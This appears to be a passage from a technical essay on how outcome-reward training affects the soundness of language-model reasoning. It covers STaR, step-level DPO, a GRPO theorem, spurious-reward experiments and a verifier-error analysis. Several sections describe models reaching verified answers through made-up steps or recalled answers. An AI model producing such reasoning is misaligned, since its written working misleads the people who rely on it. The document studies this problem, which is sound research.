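A language model's reasoning trace plays much the same role as a parser's program. However, a parser's answer comes from running its program, while a language model can write the right answer after any text.

The rationalization step in STaR makes a correct answer even weaker evidence of sound reasoning. In the basic method, the model learns nothing from problems it fails, so Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer to each of those problems in the prompt and had the model write a rationale leading to it. If the model then gave that answer, they added the rationale to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

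A correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the model has already seen that answer. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound, and the sound ones always reach the right answer. If unsound rationales reach it 5% of the time, about 95% of the accepted rationales are sound. If giving the model the answer as a hint raises that 5% to 90%, the sound share drops to about 53%. The true share could be lower, because rationalization gives hints only on problems the model has just failed.

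Rationalization nevertheless improved accuracy, from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K. The reasoning on CommonsenseQA did not obviously get worse. On questions that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR training, crowd workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale higher.

In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. This produced many more correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse. On addition problems, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

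More recent work also uses the known answer to choose among rationales. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sample several rationales for a product recommendation system and keep the one that most increases the probability of the item the customer chose next. They discard even that one if it doesn't increase the probability. This filter is stricter than accepting every rationale, but it still selects rationales for predicting the answer, which they can do without being valid.

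### Causal confusion

Fine-tuning on a solution with steps $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a problem $x$ increases the sum

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each step after the text before it. If step $y_k$ is spurious, its own term makes the model more likely to write that step in similar situations. The next term makes the model more likely to write the valid step $y_{k+1}$ after text that contains the spurious one. Nothing in the training signal indicates that $y_{k+1}$ really follows from the earlier steps, so the model may learn to associate it with $y_k$.

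*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as causal confusion, a known problem in imitation learning. For example, a driving model that learns from recordings might brake when the dashboard brake light is on, because the light and the braking always occur together.

In one example, a model solves a word problem in which Betty has half the money she needs for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The solution correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then states that the total Betty needs is 100 × 2 = 200. It then states that she needs 100 / 2 = 50, subtracts 45 and correctly concludes that she still needs $5. The false step doesn't affect the answer because the solution never uses the 200. But training on this solution makes the model more likely to write such a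 step, and on a new problem it might use the false result, which here would mean subtracting 45 from 200.

In other solutions, the answer depends on the spurious step. One problem asks for the total of 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and half as many teaspoons of salt as cups of flour. The correct amount of salt is 16 / 2 = 8 teaspoons. The model calculates 128 / 16 = 8 "cups" of salt, with no source for the 128, and reaches the correct total of 34. A model that learns this step learns to make up numbers that lead to the right answer.

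### Adding more correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues tested what happens as such solutions accumulate. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems, with solutions, in the style of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder benchmark. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2, on this data. For rejection fine-tuning, they sampled 100 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math model, kept up to four varied ones with correct answers, and trained the original DeepSeek-Math model on those.

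Training on the self-generated solutions worked as well as training on the larger models' solutions to twice as many problems. Setlur and colleagues attribute much of this to the base model already giving the self-generated text a higher probability, which let it learn from that text with less memorization.

Adding more solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping. With the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000, test error levelled off as the number of self-generated correct solutions increased from 10,000 to 50,000, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. Spurious steps could explain this, but so could overfitting to a fixed set of problems.

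To test the first explanation, the researchers inserted spurious steps at random points in accepted solutions. They chose steps from which the fine-tuned model usually went on to a wrong answer. Every altered solution still ended with the correct answer, so it would pass the verifier. One altered solution, about the weights of two bags, contains the irrelevant claim that "Keven is 2 pounds". The model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied the originals. It also often wrote more incorrect steps of this kind.

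This is good evidence that spurious steps in accepted solutions can harm a model. It is weaker evidence of how much harm they do in ordinary training, because the researchers chose steps that usually lead to wrong answers and inserted them where they did not belong. In a naturally occurring flawed positive, by contrast, the model reached the right answer from the steps at least once.

### Scoring each step by its continuations

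Setlur and colleagues' remedy is to score steps separately. To estimate the value of a partial solution, they have the model continue it several times and measure how often the continuations reach the right answer. A step's advantage is the change in value that it brings:

$$Q_i = \Pr(\text{correct answer} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_i), \qquad A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

If 8 of 10 continuations started just before a step succeed, but only 2 of 10 started just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is −0.6. In the wallet solution, the step that gives 200 scored poorly on this estimate.

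To train on these scores, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO for mathematics pairs a whole correct solution with a whole incorrect one. Like GRPO with an outcome reward, it pushes every step of a solution in the same direction, whether or not the step is valid. In their experiments, standard DPO did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

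The step-level version works as follows:

1. Sample eight incorrect solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model.
2. After each step, sample five continuations and count the step as successful if any of them reaches the right answer.
3. Find the first step that fails this test and cut the solution off there.
4. Train the model to prefer a correct solution to the cut-off one.

Setlur and colleagues prove a result for an idealized version in which the two outputs in a pair share all their steps except the last, and the advantages determine which last step is preferred. The best policy then multiplies each step's old probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

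$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \exp(A_i / \beta).$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value used for GSM8K, a step with an advantage of −0.6 has its probability multiplied by about 0.14 before rescaling. The practical procedure only approximates this, because the two members of a pair can have different earlier steps.

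The paper claims eightfold data efficiency because step-level training matched the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning reached with about eight times as many synthetic problems. Rejection fine-tuning was already twice as efficient as ordinary fine-tuning, so the further gain was about fourfold. Accuracy improved slowly with more data, so the gain in accuracy is smaller than the factor of eight suggests. By the curves that Setlur and colleagues fitted to ordinary fine-tuning, eight times the data reduces the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. Step-level training also needs more computation. For a problem with eight incorrect solutions of ten steps each, testing every step takes 400 continuations.

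Most of these experiments used bad steps from incorrect solutions, so the eightfold figure doesn't measure the benefit of removing spurious steps from correct ones. Two other results are more direct evidence of that benefit. Step-level training raised the accuracy of the model that had learned from the inserted spurious steps by more than 6%. On MATH, the researchers also cut correct solutions off at their first low-value step and added them as rejected examples, which further reduced test error at every data size they tried.

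### Why a lucky step still scores well

A step's value measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there, not whether the step is valid. In the problem of the square with 4 cm sides, suppose the model reaches 16 in 75% of its attempts, but every time after the step "the area is the sum of the four sides". That false step has an advantage of +0.25. The correct step, multiplying two sides, would get the same advantage if it also led to 16 every time.

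Setlur and colleagues describe how this can become a "downward spiral". If a model usually reaches the right answer after a spurious step, the step gets a high advantage and training makes it more common. The model then gets better at continuing from the step, which raises the step's estimated value again. Their method therefore works best on spurious steps from which the model has not yet learned to reach the right answer reliably.

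They demonstrated this limit with GPT-2, a small early language model, on a path-finding puzzle. Each puzzle is a graph with two paths leading out from a centre, and the model must write the path that ends at a given node. Only the first step is difficult, because it requires working backwards from the end. During ordinary fine-tuning, the model tends to memorize that step for each training graph. Picking a path at random would solve about half of the new puzzles. Step-level training sharply reduced test error when it began early in fine-tuning, but it did not help when it began after the model had memorized the training graphs, because the memorized first steps already had high values.

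In the test with five continuations, a model that succeeds from a given point 30% of the time will succeed at least once 83% of the time. With more attempts, a useful step is less likely to fail the test through bad luck, but a spurious step is more likely to pass through good luck. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that with many attempts, a single success can make a spurious step look critical to the solution.

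Comparing solutions has a similar weakness. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) combines many candidate traces, keeping common steps and filtering out rare ones. This should remove isolated errors, such as the stray 200 in the wallet problem, but a faulty step that the model often makes could survive.

### Later findings

Later research has supported the distinction between a step's value and its validity. *SCAN* (2025) examines judges trained on labels from sampled continuations, where a step is labelled correct if at least one continuation succeeds. It concludes that such a judge learns to estimate how likely the model writing the continuations is to reach the answer. An invalid step can therefore be labelled correct, and a valid step may be labelled incorrect if the model is too weak to finish from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses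 the same problem by correcting the labels, partly using the judge's own confidence. This improved the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 27 percentage points. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) keeps step-level preference training but scores every step with a trained judge, whose training data it produces more efficiently.

Human graders have found more flawed positives on harder problems, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found the same on synthetic school-maths problems in which a program can check every step. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces, compared with 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Training for twice as long did not change the pattern. GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps, so experiments on them probably involve fewer flawed positives than training on harder problems would.

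Other results suggest that a trace can be useful for training overall despite some faulty steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written traces can work better than fine-tuning on correct human-written ones, even when the model-written traces reach wrong final answers. Its explanation is that these traces are closer to what the trained model would write itself and still contain many valid steps. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that a model learns more easily from its own solutions.

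The text that follows a bad step may also affect what the model learns. Deng and colleagues built training examples that contain one or more wrong attempts, a short prompt to reflect after each, and then a correct solution. Fine-tuning on these raised average accuracy over six benchmarks by about three percentage points for LLaMA3-8B and two for DeepSeekMath-7B, compared with rejection fine-tuning on the same 100,000 problems. Because the training applies to the whole text, it also makes the wrong attempts more likely. Unlike a flawed positive, however, each example marks the wrong attempts as failures before starting again, so the model doesn't learn to continue from an error as if it were valid. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) also aims to teach recovery, by inserting an error into the first step and using reinforcement learning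 to reward the model for reaching the right answer anyway. The model gets the same reward whether it corrects the error or reaches the answer by luck.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tests most directly whether the damage lasts. Misra and colleagues inserted six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data, some of which paired wrong reasoning with correct final answers. They gave the model two attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if either was right. As the corrupted share of the data rose from zero to 100%, average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. They then trained every fine-tuned model with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst model finished only 1.83 percentage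 points below the one that had started from clean solutions.

The averages cover three kinds of corrupted data (wrong reasoning with correct answers, wrong reasoning with wrong answers, and correct reasoning with wrong answers), so they do not isolate the effect of flawed positives. They do show that, for one small model on easy problems, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward can undo nearly all the accuracy lost to corrupted fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on as few as eight three-line examples with wrong arithmetic before GRPO even led to higher final accuracy (69.3%) than fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions (60.7%). Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason. However, they measured the accuracy of final answers, so the recovered models could still be reaching some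 of them by unsound steps.

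## The argument that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning

Faulty reasoning steps usually lead to wrong answers, so rewarding correct answers should discourage faulty steps on average, even if nothing checks the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim for GRPO.

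### The theorem

The theorem divides a model's reasoning traces for a problem into sound and unsound ones. It has two premises:

- A sound trace leads to the correct answer with probability α, and an unsound one with a lower probability β. Wen and colleagues expect this to hold because pretraining gives models a good deal of knowledge and logic.
- The group of sampled solutions is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values, and it contains both accepted and rejected solutions.

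If a fraction $p_c$ of the traces is sound, the mean reward is

$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1 - p_c)\,\beta.$$

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound trace earns α on average, which makes its expected advantage $(\alpha - \mu)/\sigma$. An unsound trace's is $(\beta - \mu)/\sigma$. Substituting for μ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

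The first is positive and the second negative whenever α is greater than β and the model produces both kinds of trace. Wen and colleagues conclude that every update makes a sound trace more likely. They also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would speed up the improvement.

Suppose that 30% of a model's traces are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The expected advantage is about +1.00 for a sound trace and −0.43 for an unsound one. Individual solutions receive only two values:

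| Solution | Share of all solutions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound, rejected | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound, accepted (flawed positive) | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound, rejected | 56% | −0.83 |

Training still reinforces flawed positives as strongly as accepted sound solutions. It penalizes unsound reasoning on average only because most unsound traces fail. The theorem therefore offers protection against flawed positives to the extent that penalizing a faulty method where it fails also makes the model less likely to use it where it happens to give the right answer.

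Mroueh's ideal policy has no such carry-over, because it keeps accepted solutions in their original proportions. If it removed every rejected solution in this example, the share of sound traces would rise, as the theorem predicts, from 30% to 66%, but no further. Every remaining trace, sound or unsound, would reach the right answer, so α and β would both be 1 and all the advantages would be zero. If the model instead learned only which kind of reasoning to use, and each kind kept its old pass rate, the gap between α and β would remain and the sound share would approach 100%. The theorem gives the direction of each update, but not which of these outcomes is closer to what a real model does.

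### Different kinds of unsound reasoning

The probability β is an average over every unsound habit, and some habits reach the right answer much more often than others. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the point:

| Habit | Share of traces | Pass rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 30% | 0.60 | +0.64 |
| Recalling the answer and inventing steps | 10% | 0.95 | +1.40 |
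| Other unsound reasoning | 60% | 0.05 | −0.55 |

Unsound traces pass 18% of the time on average, well below 60%, so the premise holds. Yet recall has the largest expected advantage. (The total push towards it starts out smaller, because only one trace in ten uses it.)

The premise can also become false during training. Suppose each round of rejection fine-tuning gives the model the same mix of habits as its accepted solutions, while each habit keeps its pass rate. After one round, the share of sound traces rises from 30% to 59%. By then, most unsound traces rely on recall, and unsound traces pass 73% of the time on average, more often than sound ones. The sound share therefore falls to 54% in the second round and 43% in the third. Accuracy increases throughout, from 31% to 80%.

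Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their premise may fail. Pretrained models can have biases and false beliefs that appear in reasoning traces with correct answers, and training could reinforce them. They suspect that this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study the question one step at a time. In their mathematical model, a language model already has a fixed set of skills, picks one at each step, and learns only whether the final answer passed. The effect of training on a choice depends on its "task-advantage ratio":

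$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{skill chosen at this step})}{\Pr(\text{accepted} \mid \text{skill not chosen at this step})}.$$

Training makes the choice more common if the ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. When the correct skills have a clear enough advantage, the model learns the correct sequence, and the number of updates this takes grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on wrong steps even though the model is capable of the right ones.

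The ratio depends on the model as well as the problem. Suppose a weak model solves an equation only 10% of the time after setting it up correctly, but is right 30% of the time when it guesses the answer from small cases. The correct setup then has a ratio of one third, so training suppresses it. Training would favour the setup in a stronger model that solved the equation 90% of the time. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor base model can prevent training from finding even very simple correct sequences.

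Another result helps explain why soundness has no special status in GRPO. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, a paper from 2026, derives the average update for large groups:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{GRPO update}] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\nabla J,$$

where *J* is the pass rate and ∇*J* is the direction that increases it fastest. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses this to argue that outcome rewards can teach effective reasoning strategies. The same formula implies that GRPO favours sound reasoning only as far as it raises the pass rate.

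### Problems that share parameters

The theorem considers one problem at a time, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, calculate how an update on solution *y* to problem *x* affects another solution *y′* to problem *x′*. For a small learning rate η,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \, K \, A(x, y).$$

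Here *A* is the advantage of the first solution, and *K* measures how much the updates from the two solutions move the parameters in the same direction. If *K* is negative, reinforcing a sound solution to one problem makes the solution to the other problem less likely, even if it is also sound. So a positive average advantage on every problem does not guarantee steady improvement on all of them.

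Sharing parameters across problems can also favour sound reasoning. For example, adding up the sides of a square gives the right number for its area only when each side is 4 cm. If the model treats squares of all sizes alike, the penalties from the failures outweigh the reward from the one success. This works only if the training set includes problems on which the faulty method fails. Guu and colleagues described a similar cancellation among spurious programs.

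Nguyen and colleagues found interference in practice. They trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 maths problems and tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written. The updates increasingly made these solutions less likely. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose, but Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. They describe a "winner-take-all" effect, in which problems that the model already solves often dominate the training signal. The results show that progress on some problems can hinder progress on others. Because the researchers judged solutions by their final answers, it is unclear whether reasoning became less sound.

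*ReSI-Math* (2026) describes retraining Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, on a single problem. The model's successes on that problem rose from 11 out of 16 attempts to all 16, but its successes on a related family of problems fell from 64 out of 64 to 23.

### Evidence from DAPO-Qwen-32B

Wen and colleagues tested their argument on DAPO-Qwen-32B. Its developers trained it from the base model Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, using about 17,000 maths problems with integer answers. Wen and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 solutions per problem from each model. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, then judged each reasoning trace three times.

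The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary Pass@N as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook it. On Verified Pass@N, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so memorization is less likely to have affected that result.

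One of the base model's solutions shows why the two measures differ. The problem concerns rhombuses with corners on a hyperbola and diagonals that cross at the origin. The solution wrongly assumes that every such rhombus is a square, then places the crossing point away from the origin, but its final answer of 480 is correct.

The advantage was less clear elsewhere. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the base model could already solve most problems soundly with enough attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems and answers in varied forms. Wen and colleagues also compared a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with the same model after further reinforcement learning on maths. They found no clear gap at large N, even on the verified measure.

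To see when the improvement began, the researchers repeated the DAPO training. Their run took over two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with the original's 50%. Verified scores improved within the first 20 training steps, each of which included 16 parameter updates, and kept improving at later checkpoints, which fits the theorem. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. Unsound traces must therefore have been passing nearly every time on these questions. Because α and β no longer differed, an outcome reward could not improve the reasoning further.

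The evidence depends heavily on the small judge. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, accepting a trace if any, most or all of its three verdicts were favourable. Using three verdicts reduces random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. They also checked by hand cases in which a model had found the right answer but the judge accepted none of its traces. This tests whether the judge was too strict, but the trained model's score would be inflated if the judge were too lenient. The judge's instructions also treat missing steps as errors, so some brief but valid solutions may have failed. Wen and colleagues note that the results could mean the model learned to write traces in which this judge finds no errors.

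They therefore ran a test that does not depend on the judge, fine-tuning the base model on traces from different stages of training and measuring its accuracy on AIME. Later traces produced better models, and traces from the final model brought the base model close to DAPO-Qwen-32B's accuracy. This is good evidence that the traces became more useful for learning, but weaker evidence that they became sounder, because later traces produced better models even among those the judge had marked as incorrect.

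### Whether training adds new reasoning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had been more sceptical in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when the models were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, and does not add new reasoning.

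Longer training made the contrast stronger. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level benchmark, during GRPO training:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. For two problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave the trained model's solutions high probabilities, comparable to those of its own more typical solutions.

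The base model could have guessed its correct answers, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for problems that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. The base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 problems, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

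These checks answer the objection well for GSM8K but less well for AIME, where the samples are very small. Wen and colleagues examined far more AIME solutions, but relied mostly on a machine judge. The two papers also cover different models and training recipes. A better test would be to have people grade both models' rare correct answers to recent, difficult problems.

However, whether RLVR adds new reasoning is a separate question from whether it favours sound reasoning. The theorem describes a shift in probability towards sound traces that the model can already write. If training only made the base model's sound traces more common, Yue and colleagues would be right about the source of the reasoning, and the theorem would also be right about the direction of training.

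Several papers from 2026 suggest that training can extend what a model solves while also causing losses:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset the gains.
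- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) measured both effects. GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3% of those that the base model could solve.

The losses may depend on how common correct solutions are when training starts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, but can eliminate correct answers that are rare. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR stays within the base model's limits partly because problems with no accepted solution provide no signal. It proposes training on a planned sequence of problems to go beyond those limits.

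The distinction between old and new reasoning is partly a matter of scale. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small errors multiply over a long solution. Suppose a problem needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the solution about 8% of the time. It could then solve a problem that had been out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

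*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives some support to Yue and colleagues. It finds that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors, though this result covers only one type of reasoning. Overall, the 2026 findings count against the claim that RLVR never solves problems beyond the base model's reach, but they support the view that much of its benefit comes from making existing abilities more reliable. Most of these findings are based on final answers, so they provide little evidence about whether the solutions to newly solved problems are sound.

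### Random and wrong rewards

An improvement in accuracy after training does not by itself show that the reward for correct answers selected better reasoning. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested the effect of rewards that have little or nothing to do with correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH500, starting from 49.4% before training.

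| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 27.1 |
| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Answer placed in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward produced nearly three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The result depended strongly on the model, and also on the benchmark. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under all the non-random rewards, including the reward for incorrect answers, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than all the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

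The theorem cannot explain the gain from random rewards. A random reward accepts sound and unsound traces equally often, so α equals β and every expected advantage is zero. Something other than selection for correct answers must have changed the model.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its reasoning, without running it, in 65% of its solutions before training and in about 90% or more afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Before training, solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. The shift towards code probably contributed to the gain in accuracy but does not fully explain it. If those two accuracy rates had stayed the same, increasing the use of code to 90% would have raised overall accuracy to about 58%, compared with the 71% reached with random rewards.

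*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three competing explanations and considers the question open. The first is that clipping, which limits each update, unevenly strengthens the model's existing habits. The second is contamination, in which the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The third is that stronger models benefit more, since some researchers found that clipping's effect was too small and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

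Two experiments support contamination as at least part of the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined problems that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. On benchmarks with suspected contamination, the trained model was also much better at completing partial versions of those problems. This suggests that training made memorized material easier to retrieve, which resembles the recall habit in the earlier example.

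Others think contamination is too narrow an explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be strong at a type of task without having seen the test problems, and that this strength affects how it responds to training. The benefit of random rewards also varies between experiments. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that some researchers found no consistent improvement, and sometimes a decline.

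These results make accuracy gains hard to interpret without a comparison run that uses an uninformative reward. On MATH500, rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. DAPO-Qwen-32B also comes from a Qwen base model, and Wen and colleagues did not compare it with a version trained on random rewards, so some of its improvement may have come from habits that almost any reward would have strengthened. Their verified scores take the reasoning into account, but the MATH500 results measure only accuracy, so even the extra 7.7 points could include answers that the model recalled or guessed.

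## Whether training raises or lowers the share of flawed solutions

The measured effect of training on unsound reasoning depends partly on the metric. The unsound rate is the fraction of all solutions that have unsound reasoning, regardless of their answers. The flawed-positive rate is the fraction of all solutions that are flawed positives, and the flawed share is the fraction of accepted solutions that are flawed positives.

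The three measures differ widely for the model in the earlier example, which produces 30% sound traces. Of its solutions, 27% are sound and accepted, 14% are flawed positives, and the verifier rejects the other 59%. Nearly all the rejected solutions are also unsound, so the unsound rate is 70%. One ideal round of filtering leaves only the accepted solutions in their original proportions, so 66% are sound and 34% are flawed.

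| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound rate | 70% | 34% |
| Flawed-positive rate | 14% | 34% |
| Flawed share | 34% | 34% |

The unsound rate has halved, flawed positives have more than doubled, and the flawed share has not changed. Wen and colleagues' theorem is about the unsound rate, so it can hold while either of the other measures rises. The flawed share matters most to a developer who trains a second model on the accepted solutions, because it measures how much of the training data is flawed.

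If *p* is the pass rate and *q* is the share of passing solutions that are flawed, then flawed positives make up *pq* of all solutions, and sound, correct solutions make up *p*(1 − *q*). Flawed positives can therefore become more common even while *q* falls, if *p* rises enough.

### When the flawed share grows

In real training, updates to shared parameters can favour one kind of accepted solution over another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when this happens. It models training as gradient flow, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the pass rate fastest, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. The verifier is fixed and accepts every correct output along with some incorrect ones.

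They study accepted errors, which they call hacks. The mathematics only needs a fixed division of accepted outputs into wanted and unwanted ones, so it also covers flawed positives if "correct" means having both the right answer and sound reasoning. The verifier must then accept every sound solution with the right answer. An answer matcher may not meet this condition if it rejects numbers written in an unusual way.

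For each group of solutions (sound, flawed and rejected), let $s_S$, $s_F$ and $s_R$ be the gradient of the group's log-probability. This is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the group more likely as fast as possible. Training follows the gradient of the pass rate, which can be written in two ways:

$$g = p\,[(1-q)\,s_S + q\,s_F] = -(1-p)\,s_R.$$

The first expression is an average over the accepted solutions, and the second holds because whatever probability the accepted solutions gain, the rejected ones lose. The odds of a flawed rather than a sound accepted solution are *q*/(1 − *q*), and their logarithm changes at the rate $(s_F - s_S)\cdot g$. Combining the two expressions for *g* gives

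$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_F - s_S)\cdot(s_S - s_R)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_F - s_S\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

The flawed share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

Hack bias comes from the flawed positives' contribution to the training signal. It is never negative, and for fixed gradients it increases with the flawed share. This could create a feedback loop, since a model that produces more flawed positives also receives more reward for them.

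Leakage is a side effect of learning from sound solutions, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose rejected solutions rarely give a short, tidy answer, sound ones usually do, and flawed positives almost always do. A model that learns to give such answers will favour sound solutions over rejected ones, but it will favour flawed positives even more, so leakage is positive. If the model mainly learns to check its steps instead, it will favour sound solutions over flawed ones, and leakage is negative. Negative leakage can outweigh hack bias and make the flawed share fall.

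### The three-outcome case

In the simplest example, a model has one problem and three possible solutions, one of each kind. Each solution has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The leakage term is always −1 and the squared distance in the hack bias is always 2, so the bracket equals 2*q* − 1, and the flawed share grows only if it already exceeds one half.

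The cause is the bias that Guu and colleagues described for spurious programs. The more probable accepted solution receives a larger share of the gradient, even though both kinds earn the same reward. With the probabilities from the example, the log-odds change at a rate of 0.59 × (0.14 − 0.27) ≈ −0.08, so the flawed share falls.

Following these equations until the pass rate reaches 90% gives the results below. The second row swaps the starting probabilities of the sound and flawed solutions.

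| Start: sound / flawed / rejected | At a 90% pass rate | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| 27% / 14% / 59% | 72% / 18% / 10% | 34% → 20% |
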